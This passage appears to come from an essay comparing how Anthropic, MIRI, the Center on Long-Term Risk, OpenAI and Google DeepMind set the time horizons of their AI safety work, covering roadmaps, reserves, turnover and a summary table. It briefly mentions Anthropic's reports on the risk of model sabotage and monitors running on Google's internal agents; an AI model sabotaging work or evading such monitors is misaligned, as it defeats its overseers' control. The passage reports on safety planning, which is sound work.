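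The retired goal was the roadmap's only alignment goal, and it concerned Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of the values it wants its models to have. Anthropic kept the document up to date and assessed its models against it, but did less adversarial testing of its own safety arguments than it had intended. It also stopped routinely checking samples of training data, because the checks found nothing that existing reviews had missed. The company is still considering which alignment goals would be most effective, so for now the roadmap has deadlines for security, safeguards and policy but none for alignment.

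Anthropic's roadmap covers only work for which the company thinks a public deadline would help, so it does not show that the company's alignment research will end in 2026. In May, for example, Anthropic decided against a new goal on data retention because other internal processes already put enough pressure on the people responsible, but it continued the project. The roadmap is better evidence of what Anthropic has promised to finish soon than of how far ahead its researchers think.

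However, the period covered by the plan's deadlines has been getting shorter. When Anthropic revised the roadmap in May, its furthest deadline was 1 July 2027, nearly 14 months away. In October the furthest deadline was still 1 July 2027, just over eight months away, and the two policy goals Anthropic had added were both due within three months. A manufacturer using rolling planning would have extended the plan at each revision.

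That last deadline is also late for the timeline Anthropic considers plausible. If AI automated research in January 2027, the company would still have up to six months of its main security work to do. This doesn't contradict its plan, since Anthropic said only that it expected to have met most of its goals by then. But security is a bad goal to leave unfinished, because a stolen model could undo much of the other safety work.

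One of the security projects was to run AI systems on isolated networks. In May, after its first discussions, Anthropic doubted that this would be feasible within one or two years, when it thought powerful AI might arrive. It postponed the project to put more people on ordinary security improvements, but wanted a firmer basis for its view and so didn't cancel it. By October, it had built a prototype and planned to run some systems in isolated environments in the near future. A strict rule against projects that might take longer than two years would have stopped this one after those first discussions.

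Anthropic has also revised the policy behind the roadmap more and more often. The first version lasted 13 months. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on 8 July, less than five months after version 3.0. Anthropic described some of these changes as clarifications, and small corrections do little harm to plans. Still, an outside team designing a five-year project around a company's current policy should expect the policy to change several times before the project ends.

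### MIRI and the attempt to gain time

For most of its first 24 years, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) worked on how to build AI far more capable than people without causing a catastrophe. It came to believe that this research had gone far too slowly, both at the institute and elsewhere (MIRI, 2024). MIRI began to cut back its own alignment research in late 2020 and 2021, moved towards public communication and governance in 2023, and announced its new strategy in 2024.

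MIRI's *April 2024 Newsletter* (2024) gives two reasons for the change. The institute had become more pessimistic about people solving alignment in time, and relatively more hopeful that governments might agree to stop the most advanced AI development for a very long time. MIRI continued some technical research, but doubted that this research would have time to succeed unless policy gave the field more time.

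Hobbhahn and the AI companies responded to short timelines by choosing work they could finish sooner, while MIRI tried to make the timeline longer. It chose this because of how dangerous it thinks AI is, as well as when it expects AI to arrive. It considers a catastrophe on the scale of extinction extremely likely unless governments suspend frontier AI research. Anyone that pessimistic would value extra years far more than a modest improvement in safety methods.

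An international halt would give researchers decades, but most of the daily work towards it produces results much sooner. MIRI (2025) planned to produce less new material in 2026, help others who were warning their own audiences about superintelligence, and spend more time responding to the news. It has since started AI StopWatch, a news and analysis channel. Its governance staff also work out in detail how countries could stop the development of superintelligence. That work could remain useful for years if governments become interested later.

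### One-year goals at the Center on Long-Term Risk

The Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) tries to prevent AI from causing suffering on an astronomical scale, a danger known as s-risk. In *2025 Plans*, Taylor and Cook (2025) set goals for a single year. They wanted CLR to be known by December as a leader in one area of research relevant to s-risk, and to hire three researchers.

CLR planned to put most of its research effort into experiments on language models. It thought that many promising ways to reduce s-risk would depend on AI companies, government institutes and other safety researchers, and it wanted the expertise and relationships to work with them. The experiments were partly meant to build influence for later. In Ord's terms, they were self-improvement as much as direct research, and they could be useful long after the year ended.

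Taylor and Cook planned to choose by the end of March what CLR would study: how models develop different personas, how they behave in long interactions with one another, or how to get AI assistants to help with research on strategy. The last option was a bet on handing research over to AI. They expected AI companies to build excellent engineering assistants without CLR's help, but to neglect assistants for conceptual work. CLR would also use nearcasting to work out when to push for particular safety measures.

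Of the three candidates, the Center on Long-Term Risk (CLR) chose personas, according to an automatic summary posted under its *Annual Review and Fundraiser 2025*. It also concentrated on safe Pareto improvements, which are changes to how agents bargain that leave none of them worse off. This subject wasn't among the candidates and is much more theoretical. CLR had meant to become known for experiments that outsiders could easily assess, and it moved in that direction but kept a substantial line of conceptual research.

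### What shortens horizons besides timelines

An organisation can expect transformative AI to be 15 years away and still be unable to plan for more than one or two years, most obviously because of money. MIRI aims to hold at least two years of reserves, and says that this makes it easier to hire staff and start long-term projects. It expected to have $16 million at the end of 2024 and to spend $6.5–7 million in 2025. Its reserves were that large partly because it had scaled back its research ambitions.

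Changing strategy made MIRI's future income harder to predict, because it didn't know whether the people who had funded alignment research in 2019 would also fund communication and policy. In December 2025 it held its first fundraiser in six years, with a goal of $6 million. Small donors gave $1.8 million and a matching scheme added $1.6 million, a little over half the goal in total. MIRI's plans were limited partly by funding, and not by its views about AI. Before the fundraiser, it was unsure whether it would hire one or two new communications staff or many more, and it gave funding as part of the reason.

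CLR aims for 12 months of reserves, half as much as MIRI. It was looking for $400,000 to maintain those reserves and expand in 2026. The team of ten, which costs $3 million a year, would need $3 million for 12 months of reserves or $6 million for two years. Neither reserve would pay for the whole five-year programme, but a three-year grant followed by two years of reserves would just cover it.

Product releases and regular reviews also set deadlines for researchers. Under the first version of its policy, Anthropic had to test its models for dangerous abilities every three months. It finished one round three days late so that staff could do the tests properly. It then extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed, lower-quality work. Evidence that a short cycle can damage safety research is rarely this direct. Anthropic has since promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every frontier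 model clearly more capable than Claude Opus 4.5, so the pace of new models now determines how often its staff must write one.

The evidence on staff turnover is less direct. CLR's leadership changed significantly in 2025, but the organisation still chose a research focus that year. The Superalignment team ended when its leaders left, but people who spoke to Fortune also described a shortage of computing power, so their departure may not have been the only cause. Turnover does more harm to projects that depend on a few people's knowledge or on promises made to them personally.

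If a project had a one in five chance each year of losing its leaders or its funding, it would have a 64% chance of lasting two years and a 33% chance of lasting five. Nobody has measured the real rate, but even at one in ten, a five-year project would have only a 59% chance of lasting. A team comparing projects of different lengths should include this risk as well as the chance that AI arrives first.

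These pressures are difficult to separate from people's beliefs about AI. Arb Research collected company leaders' stated dates for fully automated AI research: mid-2027 at Anthropic, March 2028 at OpenAI, and between 2028 and 2035 at Google DeepMind. Google DeepMind's safety team moved towards current products too, despite its leaders' later dates, which suggests that beliefs alone don't determine horizons. This is only weak evidence for institutional pressure, because the team may not share its leaders' timelines, and current models may simply have become better subjects for research.

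### The plans side by side

Superalignment is the only plan in the table with a dated goal more than three years ahead. The other organisations do some research that could take that long, but they haven't published deadlines for it.

| Organisation and plan | Timeline assumed | Horizon of the work | What it dropped or added | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Superalignment (2023) | Superintelligence possible this decade | Medium: four years, to mid-2027 | Added a team and promised it a fifth of the computing power secured by then | OpenAI disbanded the team after about ten months; sources say the computing power never came |
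| OpenAI, automated researcher (2025) | Aims to build one by March 2028 | Short: about 29 months when announced | Replaced the goal of an automated alignment researcher with one for AI research in general | OpenAI reported meeting its "intern" target in September 2026 and kept the 2028 date |
| Google DeepMind (2025) | Wide range, with very capable AI plausible by 2030 | Methods ready at short notice, plus some undated theory | Added work on Gemini and monitoring; dropped most work on sparse autoencoders | Monitors now run on some of Google's internal agents |
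| Anthropic, Frontier Safety Roadmap (2026) | Automated research plausible from early 2027 | Short: deadlines up to July 2027 | Added policy and security goals; retired its alignment goal | Met some goals, one of them early; postponed one; several remain open |
| MIRI (2024) | Too little time for alignment research unless governments intervene | Long aim, pursued mostly through short projects | Cut alignment research; added communication and governance | Raised $3.4 million from small donors and matching towards a $6 million goal; planned less new material for 2026 |
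| Center on Long-Term Risk (2025) | No date given | Short: one-year goals that build influence for later | Added experiments on language models; kept conceptual research | Focused on personas and safe Pareto improvements; changed leadership; sought $400,000 for 2026 |
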